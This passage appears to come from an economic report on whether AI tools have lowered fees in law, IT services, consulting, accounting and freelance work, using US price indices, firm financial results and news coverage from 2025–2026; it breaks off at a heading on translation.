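For services bought by households, published price lists are the simplest source of data. Solicitors in England and Wales have had to publish prices for some common services, including house purchases and probate, since 2018. A researcher could save the same firms' pages every few months and compare their prices for the same service, without asking anyone to estimate hours. But these are routine jobs, so their prices would probably fall earlier and further than fees for work on a merger or a complex lawsuit.

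## What has happened to legal fees since AI tools arrived?

American legal fees have risen faster since OpenAI released ChatGPT than in the years before. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' producer price index for legal services rose from 307.9 in January 2025 to 316.1 in December, then jumped to 330.9 in January 2026. By March it had reached 336.6, 7.5% higher than a year earlier.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics also publishes a narrower index, for offices of lawyers only. It stood at 339.0 in October 2026, almost unchanged from 338.8 in June. A third series, in the bureau's *Producer Price Index by Commodity* (2026), groups prices by what firms sell instead of by industry. Its index for legal services was 203.6 in September 2026, up 7.3% from 189.7 a year earlier. The three series cover slightly different things, so only changes within each one are meaningful.

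A jump in January is normal. Large firms mostly sell business and commercial work, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics index for that work has risen every January since the series began in December 2014.

| Year | Change in January | Change over the whole year |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | +2.5% | +3.9% |
| 2016 | +1.6% | +3.3% |
| 2017 | +2.1% | +4.2% |
| 2018 | +2.3% | +3.4% |
| 2019 | +3.0% | +7.1% |
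| 2020 | +2.0% | +6.5% |
| 2021 | +1.0% | +5.6% |
| 2022 | +3.0% | +4.2% |
| 2023 | +3.4% | +8.6% |
| 2024 | +5.7% | +12.7% |
| 2025 | +4.4% | +8.1% |
| 2026 | +5.8% | +9.0% by April |

About four fifths of the index's rise between the end of 2014 and the end of 2025 came in January and February. In 2017, 2018 and 2022, the index ended the year lower than it had been in February. This is what we'd expect if most firms set their rates once a year, so the flat stretch from June to October 2026 isn't evidence that fees have stopped rising. If clients started to resist higher rates that autumn, most of the effect wouldn't appear before January 2027.

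The business index has also been rising faster. It rose by an average of 4.8% a year in the eight years to December 2022, just after ChatGPT came out, and by 9.8% a year in the next three years. By April 2026 it was 44% higher than in December 2022.

Firms probably update their rates more reliably than their hours when they report to the Bureau, so this is roughly a 44% rise in hourly rates. It would turn the $400 rate in the 100-hour example into $576. If AI has since cut that job to 70 hours, the client pays about $40,300, close to the original $40,000. With inflation of around 3% a year, the job is about 9% cheaper in real terms. If AI saved only 13% of the hours, the job costs 25% more than it did in 2022, before adjusting for inflation.

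Rates have therefore risen enough that a client who looks only at the total would not notice a saving of about 30%. This doesn't show that firms raised their rates because of AI.

LexisNexis' *Is The Billable Hour In Legal Dead?* (2026) draws on more than $75 billion of invoices in the company's billing software and finds that partner rates at many firms are rising well above historical norms. LexisNexis has an interest in worrying clients about their bills, but its finding agrees with the official index.

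### More revenue from about the same hours

The Am Law 100 firms reported revenue growth of 13.0% in 2025. According to Zhang and colleagues, hours rose only 0.1% at the 50 of those firms in Thomson Reuters' sample, while their worked rates rose about 9%. Rates and hours together account for only about 9% growth, leaving about four percentage points unexplained.

The gap probably comes from faster growth at the other 50 firms or in the firms' foreign offices, which the revenue figure includes. Firms may also have kept AI savings on fixed-fee work, where revenue doesn't depend on hours, but that can't explain much of the gap. If a tenth of revenue came from such work, it would have had to grow by nearly 50% in one year to account for the gap.

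| Period | Firms | Hours | Rates | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Am Law 100 | +0.1% (50 firms) | about +9% | +13.0% |
| 2025 | Thomson Reuters average | +1.9% | +7.3% | |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | Thomson Reuters average | +3.3% | +7.1% | |
| First quarter of 2026 | Thomson Reuters sample | +2.7% | +9.8% (Am Law 100) | |
| First half of 2026 | Wells Fargo sample | +4.8% | about +7% (implied) | +12.4% |

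The fourth-quarter figures come from Thomson Reuters' *2025 Q4 Law Firm Financial Index* (2026). The Thomson Reuters Institute's *Law Firm Financial Index Q1 2026* (2026) reports that rates at the top firms rose by more than 12% in the next quarter. The last row is from the bank Wells Fargo, whose sample of more than 140 firms includes 69 of the Am Law 100. Hours across the sample grew at close to the highest rate the bank has recorded, according to LawFuel's *US Law Firm Revenue Jumps 12.4% in First Half of 2026* (2026).

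Cheaper firms gained most of the new work in 2025. Thomson Reuters found that hours at midsize firms (those outside the 200 largest) grew by nearly 5% in the second half of the year, while growth at the 100 largest firms, the Am Law 100, stayed below 2%. The largest firms' hours fell for much of the year. Their lawyers' standard rates had just passed an average of $1,000 an hour, compared with about $600 at other firms.

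The midsize firms' advantage may not have lasted. Thomson Reuters' *Q2 2026 LFFI* (2026) shows that billable hours per lawyer, the industry's measure of productivity, were rising at the 200 largest firms and falling at midsize ones.

### Why have rates risen so fast?

Average rates might have risen partly because the mix of work has changed. The largest firms are concentrating on deals for private equity funds, which pay the highest fees, and Thomson Reuters describes successful partners in other fields leaving those firms for cheaper ones.

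But the official index mostly holds the mix of work constant. If a changing mix had caused most of the rise in average rates, the index should have risen much less than they did. Instead, the business index was 10.3% higher on average in 2025 than in 2024, while worked rates at the average firm rose 7.3%. The samples differ, so the exact gap isn't very informative, but most of the increase in rates must come from firms charging more for the same kind of work.

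Clients, however, spent less per hour on the average legal service in 2025 than in 2024, according to Thomson Reuters, because they moved work to cheaper firms. The shift from large to midsize firms looks too small to explain the drop by itself. Suppose clients bought half of their hours from large firms at $1,000 and half from midsize firms at $600, an average of $800. If those rates rose by 9% and 7%, and the midsize firms worked 5% more hours, the average would rise to about $861. To bring it back to $800, the large firms' share of the hours would have to fall from 50% to 35%, but their hours didn't fall over the year. Clients must also have chosen cheaper firms within each group or used more junior lawyers, unless the Thomson Reuters figure describes clients who moved more work than most.

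A busy market better explains the rising rates. In 2025, tariffs, trade wars and abrupt changes in regulation gave companies more reasons to consult lawyers, and both deal work and litigation grew. In 2026, the AI boom added work, because companies need lawyers when they build and finance data centres. Investment in AI may therefore have increased law firms' revenue more than the use of AI in legal work has.

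The boom didn't depend on mergers. Thomson Reuters' *Q4 2025 LFFI* (2026) describes a sharp slowdown in merger work at the end of 2025, while bankruptcy and other work that grows in bad times picked up. Firms had set their 2025 rates in January, before the slowdown. When they set new rates in January 2026, they raised them by more than they had the year before.

Rising costs account for part of the increase. In 2025, spending per lawyer rose by 3.8% for associates and 4.9% for everyone else, and overheads per lawyer rose by 4.3%. The number of lawyers also grew by 2.9% while hours grew by only 1.9%, so the cost of an average billable hour rose by roughly 5%. Rates rose by 7.3%, which left firms with a larger margin on each hour. The faster growth in headcount suggests that the average firm was not short of lawyers.

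Firms need some market power to raise prices by more than their costs rise. The Am Law 100 have plenty, as their profits per lawyer have grown 53.7% since 2019 even as clients moved work elsewhere. Thomson Reuters reports that profits have followed rates very closely in recent years, with the first signs of a change at the end of 2025.

In the premium-firm model, AI can strengthen this power by improving cheaper rivals until only the least price-sensitive clients stay with the premium firm. The 2025 figures partly fit the model, since the expensive firms raised their rates the most and the cheaper ones gained the most hours. But in the example where only the rival adopted AI, the premium firm raised its price by 7% and lost a third of its jobs. The actual expensive firms raised their rates by about 9% and lost no hours over the year. Their rivals also raised rates, although the model holds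 the rival's fee constant. Growing client demand is a simpler explanation for both facts.

### Are firms keeping the savings from AI?

Firms do not seem to have raised their rates mainly to keep the savings from AI, because the increases did not get larger as the tools improved. The business index rose fastest in 2024, by 12.7%, when legal AI was much weaker than it is now, and rose by 8.1% in 2025. Thomson Reuters dates the start of the upward trend in rates to 2021, before ChatGPT.

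Some firms have also considered using AI to justify higher rates. But according to Thomson Reuters, law firm leaders worry more about proving that they are still worth their current rates, and they aren't yet confidently telling clients that an hour of work done with AI should cost more.

The division of work within firms doesn't suggest that AI has reduced junior lawyers' total hours either. In the second quarter of 2026, associates' hours grew solidly and those of partners without a share of the firm grew even faster, while the hours of partners with a share fell. If AI were removing junior work faster than clients were bringing in new work, we'd expect associates' hours to fall. AI could still have cut the associate hours each job takes, with more jobs making up the difference.

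Another test is whether lawyers lost more hours in the areas of law where AI performs best. The first two columns below come from Zhang and colleagues, who compared hours at large firms with how many criteria Claude Sonnet 4.6 met in the June 2026 evaluation. The last column shows how prices changed between December 2025 and March 2026 for areas of law where the Bureau of Labor Statistics has a similar category.

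| Area of law | AI score | Change in hours, 2022–2025 | Recent change in price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patent lawsuits | 85.7% | −2.7% | +5.8% (all intellectual property) |
| Patent applications | 85.7% | −0.1% | |
| Tax | 83.9% | −2.8% | +8.5% |
| Litigation | 82.4% | +8.8% | |
| Bankruptcy | 81.9% | +4.3% | |
| Corporate | 81.3% | +3.5% | +7.0% |
| Labour and employment | 80.9% | +5.3% | +6.9% |
| Real estate | 80.2% | −1.6% | +4.2% |

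Patent and tax lawyers lost hours, but so did real estate lawyers, whose area has the lowest AI score. The rank correlation between AI score and change in hours is −0.36. With only eight areas, a correlation at least that strong in either direction would arise by chance almost 40% of the time.

Much of the difference between areas of law also existed before lawyers could use generative AI. Hours on patent lawsuits fell by 12% between 2019 and 2022. The correlation between the AI score and hours in 2022 was −0.65, stronger than the correlation between the score and the later change in hours. Tax hours recovered in 2026 after a weak period, while hours on intellectual property stayed roughly flat.

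Prices don't show the expected pattern either. Tax prices rose the most in the table, although AI scores well on tax. Intellectual property prices rose by 10.6% in January and fell by 4.3% in February, but a single monthly fall after such a large rise is weak evidence that AI is lowering prices.

This is a weak test, because the AI scores differ by less than six points, and an area with more hours might also have many more jobs. It would detect AI eliminating a large part of one specialty, but probably not a 10% saving on each job across all specialties.

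Firms are probably keeping some of the savings, particularly on fixed-fee work. Other savings may not have changed bills, if AI replaced time that partners used to write off. But the timing suggests that rates would have risen quickly even without AI. Inflation briefly exceeded the growth in rates in 2022, and firms responded with much larger annual increases. Busy clients accepted those increases, so firms have had little reason to stop so far.

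### Clients ask for their share

Most clients haven't tried hard to get the savings from AI. Thomson Reuters' *The $2,000 hour problem* reports that over 80% of senior corporate lawyers don't require their outside firms to use AI. In October 2025, the Association of Corporate Counsel and the software company Everlaw published one of the surveys behind that finding. Most clients don't know whether or how their firms use generative AI.

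Some large clients now ask firms for lower bills, which is a separate demand from requiring them to use AI. A restructuring partner told the financial news service 9fin that the question comes up in "almost every pitch I see". At Norton Rose, two thirds of the lawyers regularly use AI tools. A lawyer there told Bloomberg Government that clients don't explicitly ask to see the AI savings on their bills, but she believes they imply it (*AI, Billing Emerge as Crossroads for Texas Law Firms and Clients*). Only a few of the firm's clients, in finance and healthcare, caution against using AI on their matters.

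The most specific demands come from three Wall Street banks, whose plans the Financial Times reported around the start of September 2026:

- Goldman Sachs has asked its law firms how much AI saves them and wants a share, according to two people quoted in a Chinese summary of the report, 金融界's *摩根士丹利和花旗要求律所降费 分享AI带来的效益* (2026).
- Citigroup now asks firms that bid for its work to explain their AI savings. Adam Meshel, its global head of legal, expects a new working model to be in place within about a year, as eDiscovery Today's *Wall Street Banks* (2026) reports.
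- Morgan Stanley plans to put most of its outside legal work through competitive bidding and alternatives to hourly billing, such as fixed fees, by the end of 2026, according to HCAMag's *AI is threatening to disrupt this profession's pay*.

Meshel expects that if AI reduces the hours on a matter, costs will "come down significantly per transaction". For that to happen, Citigroup also has to limit the hourly rate. If a firm cuts the example job to 70 hours but raises its $400 rate by 9.8% a year, the bill falls by 23% in the first year but returns to its original level in less than four years.

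Asking firms how many hours they save also gives them a reason to understate the number. A firm that admits to saving 30 hours invites the bank to ask for a discount of 30 hours' fees, while a rival that admits to saving ten looks less efficient but keeps more money. Competitive bidding largely avoids this problem because the bank can compare prices without knowing anyone's hours. Morgan Stanley's plan therefore seems more likely than Goldman Sachs's question to lower the price of a job, at least for work that several firms can do.

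None of the three banks has reported how much it has saved. Even if their plans work, the savings may not show up in published hourly rates.

Clients' stated plans have also predicted their spending poorly. In late 2025, corporate lawyers' spending plans were close to their pandemic lows, and Thomson Reuters forecast that law firms' hours would be shrinking by the middle of 2026. Instead, hours grew strongly. Clients may find it easier to plan a smaller legal budget than to turn down advice when they face a lawsuit or a new tariff.

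Still, the banks have changed how they buy legal work, which is stronger evidence than survey answers. *Law firms' billing model faces disruption as clients turn to AI* (Harris-Davison, 2026) also reports that more companies are using AI to do legal work themselves. Wells Fargo's figures show that in the first half of 2026, firms took 5% longer to collect their money, and the value of work they had not yet been paid for grew by 17.7%, faster than their revenue. Some clients may be disputing their bills, but a sudden increase in work would have a similar effect.

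### Cheaper lawyers, with and without AI

A client can already save more by moving to a midsize firm than AI saves in the 100-hour example. Midsize firms often charge 40% less than the largest firms. If a large firm charges $1,000 an hour, the job costs $100,000 there and $60,000 at a midsize firm that needs the same 100 hours. If the large firm used AI to cut the job to 70 hours and kept its rate, it would charge $70,000. A midsize firm that made the same cut in hours would charge $42,000.

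Firms built around AI can charge much less for simple work. In May 2025, the Solicitors Regulation Authority for England and Wales authorised Garfield, a firm that uses AI to help businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 through the small claims court. At its launch, Garfield advertised a polite reminder letter for £2 and a formal letter before legal action for £7.50. A solicitor who charged £200 an hour and spent half an hour on the formal letter would bill £100, about 13 times as much.

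Without Garfield, many of the creditors who use it would probably write the letter themselves or give up rather than hire a solicitor. The winner in the small claims court usually can't recover the cost of a lawyer, so paying one several hundred pounds to chase a £1,000 debt rarely makes sense. Debt letters are also among the easiest legal documents to standardise, so their price is a poor guide to how AI could affect the legal fees for a merger.

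So far, such firms haven't visibly hurt the large ones. *Top 10 march on but clouds on horizon for other big firms* (Rose, 2026) reports that the 100 largest British firms were still growing in October 2026, although the accounting firm PwC found a widening gap between the top ten and the rest. PwC warned that disruptive competitors may be a "strategic blind spot" for them.

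## What has happened to fees in consulting, accounting and IT services?

While law firms were raising their rates, IT services companies were under pressure to cut theirs. These companies write, test and maintain software for other businesses, and some also run their clients' payrolls and help desks. The largest include Accenture, Tata Consultancy Services (TCS) and Infosys. The industry calls this pressure "AI deflation". Business Standard's *Accenture bets on AI, targets mid-single-digit growth for next two years* (2026) describes it as clients wanting more services at a lower cost as AI automates more of the work.

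Consulting clients are asking for savings too, but there is little public evidence of how much they have obtained. Accountants' prices in the United States were still rising at the end of 2025.

### IT services: the price can fall before the hours do

Companies that outsource software maintenance usually sign contracts lasting several years. In *AI替代咨询师，为什么埃森哲收入还在涨？*, the Chinese business news site 界面新闻 (2026) gives an example in which AI shrinks a team of 100 engineers to 70. If the client pays for the team's time, its bill falls as engineers leave the project.

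At renewal, the client can get the saving sooner. Suppose the contract is being extended for five years, each engineer costs the supplier $70,000 a year, and both sides expect AI to reduce the team gradually, from 95 people in the first year to 60 in the fifth. The client asks for a flat price based on the average saving, and they settle on $7.5 million a year.

| Year | Price | Engineers, if AI saves what both sides expect | Left for the supplier | Engineers, if AI saves half as much | Left for the supplier |
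|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old contract | $10.0m | 100 | $3.00m | 100 | $3.00m |
| 1 | $7.5m | 95 | $0.85m | 97.5 | $0.68m |
| 2 | $7.5m | 85 | $1.55m | 92.5 | $1.03m |
| 3 | $7.5m | 75 | $2.25m | 87.5 | $1.38m |
| 4 | $7.5m | 65 | $2.95m | 82.5 | $1.73m |
| 5 | $7.5m | 60 | $3.30m | 80 | $1.90m |

The price drops 25% on the first day, although the team has shrunk by only 5%. If AI saves as much as both sides expect, the supplier keeps 29% of its revenue over the five years, about the same as before. If AI saves half as much, the client still pays the lower price and the supplier keeps 18%.

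The IT client can demand the discount in advance, whereas a law firm's client has to find out that a job took fewer hours and then argue for a smaller bill. The IT client can do this because it knows far more about what it is buying. It has records of how many faults the supplier fixed and how quickly, and often of how many engineers did the work. It can also invite other companies to bid. A supplier that refuses to cut its price could lose the whole $10 million and be left with 100 idle engineers. Rivals may not have achieved the savings yet either, but they can still promise them, so the contract may well go to whichever bidder is most optimistic about AI.

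These cuts reach a supplier's revenue slowly, because only some of its contracts expire each year. If contracts last five years and expire evenly, a fifth come up for renewal each year, and a 25% cut at renewal reduces revenue from these contracts by about 5% a year. A company that gets half its revenue from them loses about 2.5% of its total revenue a year. After five years it will have repriced every contract and its revenue will stop falling, unless the tools have improved so much that clients ask for a second cut.

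### What contracts and company accounts show

The research firm ISG tracks technology contracts worth at least $5 million a year. The worldwide value of these contracts rose 43% in the second quarter of 2026 from a year earlier, according to ISG figures cited by 界面新闻. Most of that growth came from cloud computing and software that clients rent, which rose 65%. Managed services, where a supplier runs part of a client's operations, grew only 2.7%, and IT outsourcing fell 3%. In the United States, managed services fell 12% and IT outsourcing fell 23%. ISG says AI is eroding the value of contracts that depend on labour, and a drop in the work of building and maintaining applications was one of the main causes of the American decline.

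A contract's value is its price multiplied by the amount of work, so a 23% fall in value doesn't mean prices fell 23%. Clients may have signed fewer or smaller contracts. A few very large deals can also change a quarterly figure a lot. Still, labour-based contracts shrank while clients were spending heavily on other technology, so a general shortage of money can't be the whole explanation.

The Indian companies sell more of this labour-based work, and they are growing slowly. The table shows their results for July to September 2026. The growth figures come from EconoTimes' *HCLTech Leads Four Major Indian IT Firms in Q2 Revenue Growth* (2026) and exclude the effect of exchange-rate changes.

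| Company | Revenue growth on the previous quarter | AI's share of revenue | Operating margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| HCLTech | 2.3% | | |
| Infosys | 1.2% | 10.5% | 21% |
| TCS | 0.5% | just over 10% | 24% |
| Wipro | none | | |

TCS's revenue rose 2.4% from a year earlier in dollars, to $7.642 billion, according to EconoTimes' *TCS and Infosys Report AI Metrics as 'Anti-AI' Thesis Lacks Flow Data* (2026). That is slow growth for a company whose clients are all trying to adopt a new technology.

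Infosys's older business, meaning everything other than AI work, appears to be shrinking. *Infosys Q2 Earnings* (Gandharv, 2026) reports that AI work grew from 8.2% of the company's revenue to 10.5% in a single quarter. Since total revenue grew by 1.2%, revenue from everything else must have fallen by about 1.3%, or roughly 5% at an annual rate. That is about what we would expect from the renewal example. But Infosys decides what counts as AI revenue. If a client adds AI tools to an old maintenance contract, Infosys may reclassify the contract as AI work, and the older business would appear to shrink even if the price stayed the same.

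The value of newly signed contracts can make business look better than it is. TCS reported $9.6 billion in new contracts for the quarter, more than its revenue for that period. Companies in this industry usually report total contract value, which adds up every year of a deal and often includes renewals. In the example, the supplier would announce a $37.5 million contract even as its yearly revenue from that client fell by a quarter. Business Standard's *Large TCVs mask weakness in small deals at leading Indian IT companies* (2026) finds that large contracts are holding up the totals while smaller projects suffer from AI-led pricing pressure and clients' reluctance to spend on optional work.

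Profit margins alone don't show how much of the savings from AI clients received. TCS and Infosys held their margins steady in the September quarter, and Dhruvaraj (2026), in *India's IT firms hold margins as AI gains offset cost pressures*, gives AI-led productivity as one of the reasons. But a company can hold its margin steady while cutting its price by more than it saves. Suppose TCS sells a piece of work for $100 that costs it $76, and AI reduces the cost by $20. If TCS also cuts the price by $20, its margin rises from 24% to 30%. To keep the margin at 24%, it would have to cut the price by about $26. Margins also fall when wages go up, and rise when the rupee weakens if a company earns dollars and pays its staff in rupees. Free Press Journal's *IT Sector Faces Muted Q2 Results* (2026) predicted that the rupee would support margins in this same quarter.

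Business Standard's *India's IT companies likely to see sombre H1 FY27 as weakness persists* (2026) lists economic uncertainty and geopolitical tension alongside AI-led price cuts as problems for the industry. All three reduce revenue. Comparing the price of the same work before and after a contract renewal would separate their effects, but none of the companies publishes those prices.

Analysts disagree about whether the worst is over. A report covered in IANS's *IT Q2 results beat low expectations, but demand recovery pushed to FY28* (2026) forecasts that pricing pressure and disruption from AI will delay a recovery in demand until the financial year that starts in April 2027. The brokerage Kotak Neo thinks the pricing pressure is already moderating, according to EconoTimes' *TCS Reports $3.1 Billion Annualized AI Revenue, More Than 10% of Sales* (2026). That could be only because many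 clients have already renewed at a lower price. But clients who signed contracts in 2024 that run until 2029 have yet to renew, and AI tools will be much better by then.

### Why Accenture is still growing

Accenture's revenue for the year to August 2026 was $74.2 billion, up 5% in local currencies. In June, Accenture (2026) had forecast growth of 3% to 4%. Revenue grew 7% in the last quarter, with the same growth in both consulting and managed services.

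Julie Sweet, Accenture's chief executive, told investors in October that AI efficiencies could affect the business "more than ever before", but she expects new demand to be far larger than the demand AI replaces. If lower renewal prices cost Accenture 2.5% of its revenue, as in the example above, new work would have had to add about 7.5%, or $5.2 billion, for revenue to grow by 5%.

Some of that new work comes from installing AI. 界面新闻 describes a bank that wants an AI agent to answer customers' questions. A demonstration is easy, because a model can answer general questions once it has the product documents. To help a particular customer, the agent also needs the customer's identity, products and account status, which may be held in several systems built in different decades. Somebody has to connect those systems, decide what the agent may look up or change, record what it does, and arrange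 for a person to take over when something goes wrong. The bank therefore buys a much larger project, even though each task needs fewer people.

This explains well why revenue has held up so far, but it's less clear that revenue will keep holding up. A bank connects its old systems only once, although it will need someone to maintain the agent afterwards, and AI is getting better at the connecting. Accenture's growth also includes the sales of companies it has bought. In June it agreed to buy three cybersecurity firms for $4.18 billion, according to *Accenture stock drops 20%, buys $4.18bn of cybersecurity* (Dina, 2026).

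More than 65% of Accenture's new bookings in the year were at a fixed price, including outcome-based contracts. On those projects, Accenture keeps any savings from AI until the next negotiation. *Accenture CEO* (Fairfield, 2026) reports that productivity gains from AI raised revenue per employee in 2026 and that the company plans to hire more slowly than before. Both are consistent with Accenture keeping part of its savings, but also with it passing all of them on to clients and selling more projects, so they don't show how its prices have changed.

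In one case published by IBM, six people working with AI did what used to take a team of 30. If IBM charged for their time at the old rates, that client's bill would fall by 80%. Yet revenue at IBM's consulting division rose 1% in the second quarter of 2026, after adjusting for exchange rates. The case is presumably one of IBM's best, and most of its contracts can't be like it yet. Accenture's faster growth suggests that suppliers with the widest range of services find it easiest to replace the work that AI removes, though IBM and Accenture differ in many other ways.

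### Consulting: clients ask, but few prices are public

Management consultants mostly quote one price for a whole phase of work, so a fall in price would appear in a proposal that only the client sees. The official price index isn't much help in detecting one, because it tracks hourly rates better than the hours a project takes.

At the end of August, The Irish Times' *Consultants head for a showdown with their own clients* (2026) reported that companies were pressing for savings from Accenture and from the Big Four accounting firms (Deloitte, PwC, EY and KPMG), which also run large consulting businesses. Wall Street banks have made similar demands of their lawyers. In both cases, the demands are limited evidence of lower fees, because clients may not get the savings they ask for.

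Some consulting work has disappeared instead of getting cheaper. KPMG's global head of consulting told CNBC in November 2026 that some of the advice clients used to pay for no longer exists as a business. Suppose a firm used to charge $1 million for an eight-week study of a new market, including two weeks spent collecting facts about competitors. If the client now does that part itself with an AI tool, it buys six weeks and pays $750,000. The firm's revenue falls by a quarter, but its price per week stays the same. If the firm used to sell the competitor research as a separate report, it loses the whole fee for that report. The KPMG statement is credible because an executive has little reason to invent such a loss, but it doesn't include how much revenue the lost work used to bring in.

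Accenture's consulting revenue, which includes designing and installing computer systems as well as strategy, rose 8% between the 2022 and 2026 financial years, from about $34.1 billion to $36.9 billion. That was less than inflation. Its managed services revenue grew 36%, from $27.5 billion to $37.3 billion. This growth seems at odds with AI deflation, since managed services include much of the routine work that AI does best. Clients may have outsourced more of that work partly because it got cheaper, but these figures can't show that.

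Consulting would probably have slowed down without AI. During the pandemic, companies hired consultants to move their business online and reorganise supply chains. Ward-Brennan (2026), in *The Big Four must wake up from their pandemic dream*, calls this a "sugar rush" that gave the Big Four false hope of double-digit growth. Accenture's results also suggest that AI didn't cause the whole slowdown. Most of its weak years in consulting came before AI agents could do much of a consultant's work, and its consulting revenue grew 7% in the summer of 2026, when the tools were at their best.

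Some firms hope to avoid arguing with clients about hours by charging for results, as McKinsey does in a venture with Amazon. Suppose a consultant's fee is 10% of the costs it cuts for a client. If it cuts $20 million, it earns $2 million whether the project took 2,000 hours or 1,000. When AI reduces the hours, the consultant's profit rises until clients start to bargain over the 10%.

Outcome-based contracts are still a small part of the market. Malik (2026), in *Indian IT Companies Embrace Outcome-Based Pricing Amid AI Revolution*, reports a small increase at Indian IT companies, mainly in short AI projects with results that are easy to measure. TCS has seen more of these contracts where AI agents run a client's back office. Infosys has often discussed them with clients but has seen no significant increase in contracts. Cognizant is the exception, as 45% of the contracts it signs to run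 clients' business processes are priced this way. However, that figure covers only one part of the company, and Malik's definition includes payment for usage as well as for results. A client that pays $2 for each invoice processed is paying for a unit of work, and will ask for a lower price when a machine does the processing.

### Accounting: prices are still rising

The Bureau of Labor Statistics has a price index for the main services of certified public accountants in the United States, such as audits and tax returns. The table compares it with the index for business legal work.

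| Period | Accountants' prices | Business legal prices |
|---|---|---|
| December 2014 to December 2022, average per year | +1.9% | +4.8% |
| 2023 | +6.5% | +8.6% |
| 2024 | +1.5% | +12.7% |
| 2025 | +5.1% | +8.1% |

Accountants, like lawyers, have raised their prices faster since ChatGPT came out than they did before, but by much less than lawyers have. Their price index rose 13.6% in the three years to December 2025, or about 4% after inflation of around 3% a year.

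The index fell 4.7% between February and November 2024. If AI had caused the drop, prices should have kept falling as the tools improved, but in 2025 they more than recovered. A longer fall followed the 2008 financial crisis. The index fell 3.6% between January 2008 and June 2012, and didn't pass its old level until July 2014. So accountants' prices can fall, and the official index can detect it, at least when the cause is weak demand. The index has more trouble detecting a saving in hours, for the same reasons as in law.

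Accountants' fee rises also seem less concentrated in January than lawyers'. In 2025, most of the year's rise came between April and July. That timing would make sense for firms that are busy with tax returns until April, though one year of data is weak evidence of a pattern.

The best-known example of AI lowering an audit fee is KPMG's negotiation with its own auditor. Grant Thornton's British firm audits the accounts of KPMG's international umbrella organisation. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that KPMG had argued that AI made the work cheaper, and had threatened to change auditors if Grant Thornton didn't reduce its fee. The fee fell from $416,000 in 2024 to $357,000 in 2025, a cut of 14%.

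The audit was small and the client was unusual. KPMG knows how many hours each part of an audit takes and which parts AI can do, so Grant Thornton could hardly claim that the work took as long as ever. The finance director of a furniture manufacturer doesn't have that knowledge. Still, the case shows that an auditor will pass on part of the saving to a client that understands the work and is willing to leave. KPMG's own clients can also cite the case when they ask KPMG for lower fees.

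### Why audit fees may move differently

In most professions, AI lets clients do some of the work themselves, but the law requires public companies to use an independent auditor, however good their own software is. This protects auditors from losing the work altogether. Lower fees also wouldn't make companies buy more audits, so the firms as a group have a strong reason not to start a price war, although each would like to win clients from the others.

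Fixed fees slow the decline further. Suppose an audit takes 5,000 hours, costs the firm $140 an hour and sells for $1 million. If AI removes 1,000 hours, the firm saves $140,000 and keeps all of it that year. When the two sides negotiate next year's fee, the client might get half of the saving, or $70,000. But if the firm also gets its usual 5% increase, the new fee is $980,000. The client's accounts will show a fall of 2%, which many people would take as a sign that AI had made hardly any difference.

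A company's board also has reasons not to push too hard for lower audit fees. Directors choose the auditor partly to reassure investors, and a much cheaper audit could look careless. Changing firms takes a lot of the finance department's time, because the new auditor has to learn how the business works. In Britain, large listed companies have to invite bids for their audit at least every ten years. A cut of 20% or 30% would probably appear first in those bids, since each bidder has to price the work afresh.

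The work could also expand. Auditors traditionally check a sample of transactions because nobody has time to read all of them. Software can examine every one, but someone then has to investigate the unusual ones. If a sample of 200 invoices used to produce four questions, a check of all 50,000 might produce a thousand. Even if AI answered nine tenths of those, staff would have a hundred to answer instead of four. Regulators might come to expect the fuller check, and the fee would then pay for a better audit instead of falling.

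Paul Griggs, the head of PwC in the United States, says the firm hired fewer consultants and accountants in 2026 than two years earlier (The Next Web, *PwC is hiring fewer consultants and accountants*). He expects this to continue while the firm hires more engineers and data scientists. If PwC does the same audits at the same fees with fewer juniors, its partners are keeping the savings. We can't tell from the hiring figures alone whether this is happening, because PwC would also hire fewer people if it expected to sell less work.

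### What the fall in share prices means

Investors became very pessimistic about these companies in 2026. Accenture's shares fell by nearly a fifth on June 18, their worst day ever, which left them down about 50% since the start of the year, according to 财新网's *AI时代，咨询比软件业面临更暗淡的黄昏？* (2026). *Consulting Firms Face AI Threat as Shares Slide Up to 57%* (Holloway, 2026) reports that Accenture lost more than 57% of its market value over the 12 months to late June, and its French competitor Capgemini lost nearly 40%.

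Accenture's revenue grew the whole time. In the results that caused the June crash, it was 5.6% higher than a year earlier (Jain and Khandelwal, 2026, *Accenture postQ*). But new bookings had fallen by 2% and were especially weak in managed services. Bookings become revenue later, so investors took the weak bookings as a warning about the years ahead.

A small change in expected growth can halve a share price. In the simplest model,

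share price = next year's payout per share ÷ (return investors require − expected growth rate)

If a company will pay out $5 a share next year, and investors require a 9% return and expect the payout to grow by 5% a year forever, the share is worth $125. If they come to expect growth of only 1%, the share is worth half as much, $62.50, even though the company hasn't lost any clients or cut its fees.

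A crash like Accenture's is therefore a forecast about profits. Investors may expect AI to lower the price of each project, clients to do more work themselves, or AI companies to start selling the same services. Any of these would reduce profits, and it isn't possible to tell from the share price which one investors expect. Gateley, a legal and professional services group listed in London, lost more than 60% of its value in the same 12 months, while hourly rates in law were rising in the United States and the largest British law firms were growing.

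The forecast also changes quickly. On October 1, after Accenture reported a strong summer quarter, its shares rose more than 17% in a day, to about $214, though the prices in its contracts can't have changed much overnight. Sirois (2026), in *Accenture Lost 15% Over a Year*, puts the loss over the 12 months to that point at only 15%, although the shares had at one point fallen nearly 60% below their peak.

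Accenture's management has made the opposite forecast. It is aiming for mid-single-digit revenue growth in the 2027 and 2028 financial years, and possibly faster growth from 2029. Sweet has an obvious interest in sounding confident, but investors were equally confident of their view in June and had revised much of it by October. This disagreement doesn't cover most of the Big Four's work or any of McKinsey's, because partners own those firms and there is no share price to track.

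## What has happened to prices on open freelance markets?

Big consulting and IT contracts can run for five years, so their prices respond slowly to AI. On freelance platforms such as Upwork and Fiverr, clients post jobs that may take a few hours or days, and freelancers from many countries bid for them. The two sides agree a new price for each job, so if AI makes a task quicker, the next job can be priced lower.

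Freelancers also have little protection from competitors. Nobody needs a licence to design a logo or write a product description, and few clients pick a freelancer for a famous name. Many people are also looking for work. In the data from Liu and colleagues' (2023) *"Generate" the Future of Work through AI*, most freelancers had earned nothing even before ChatGPT came out. We therefore expect prices to fall sooner here than in law or audit. Studies of these platforms have mostly found fewer jobs, though, and there is less evidence on prices.

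### Translation before chatbots

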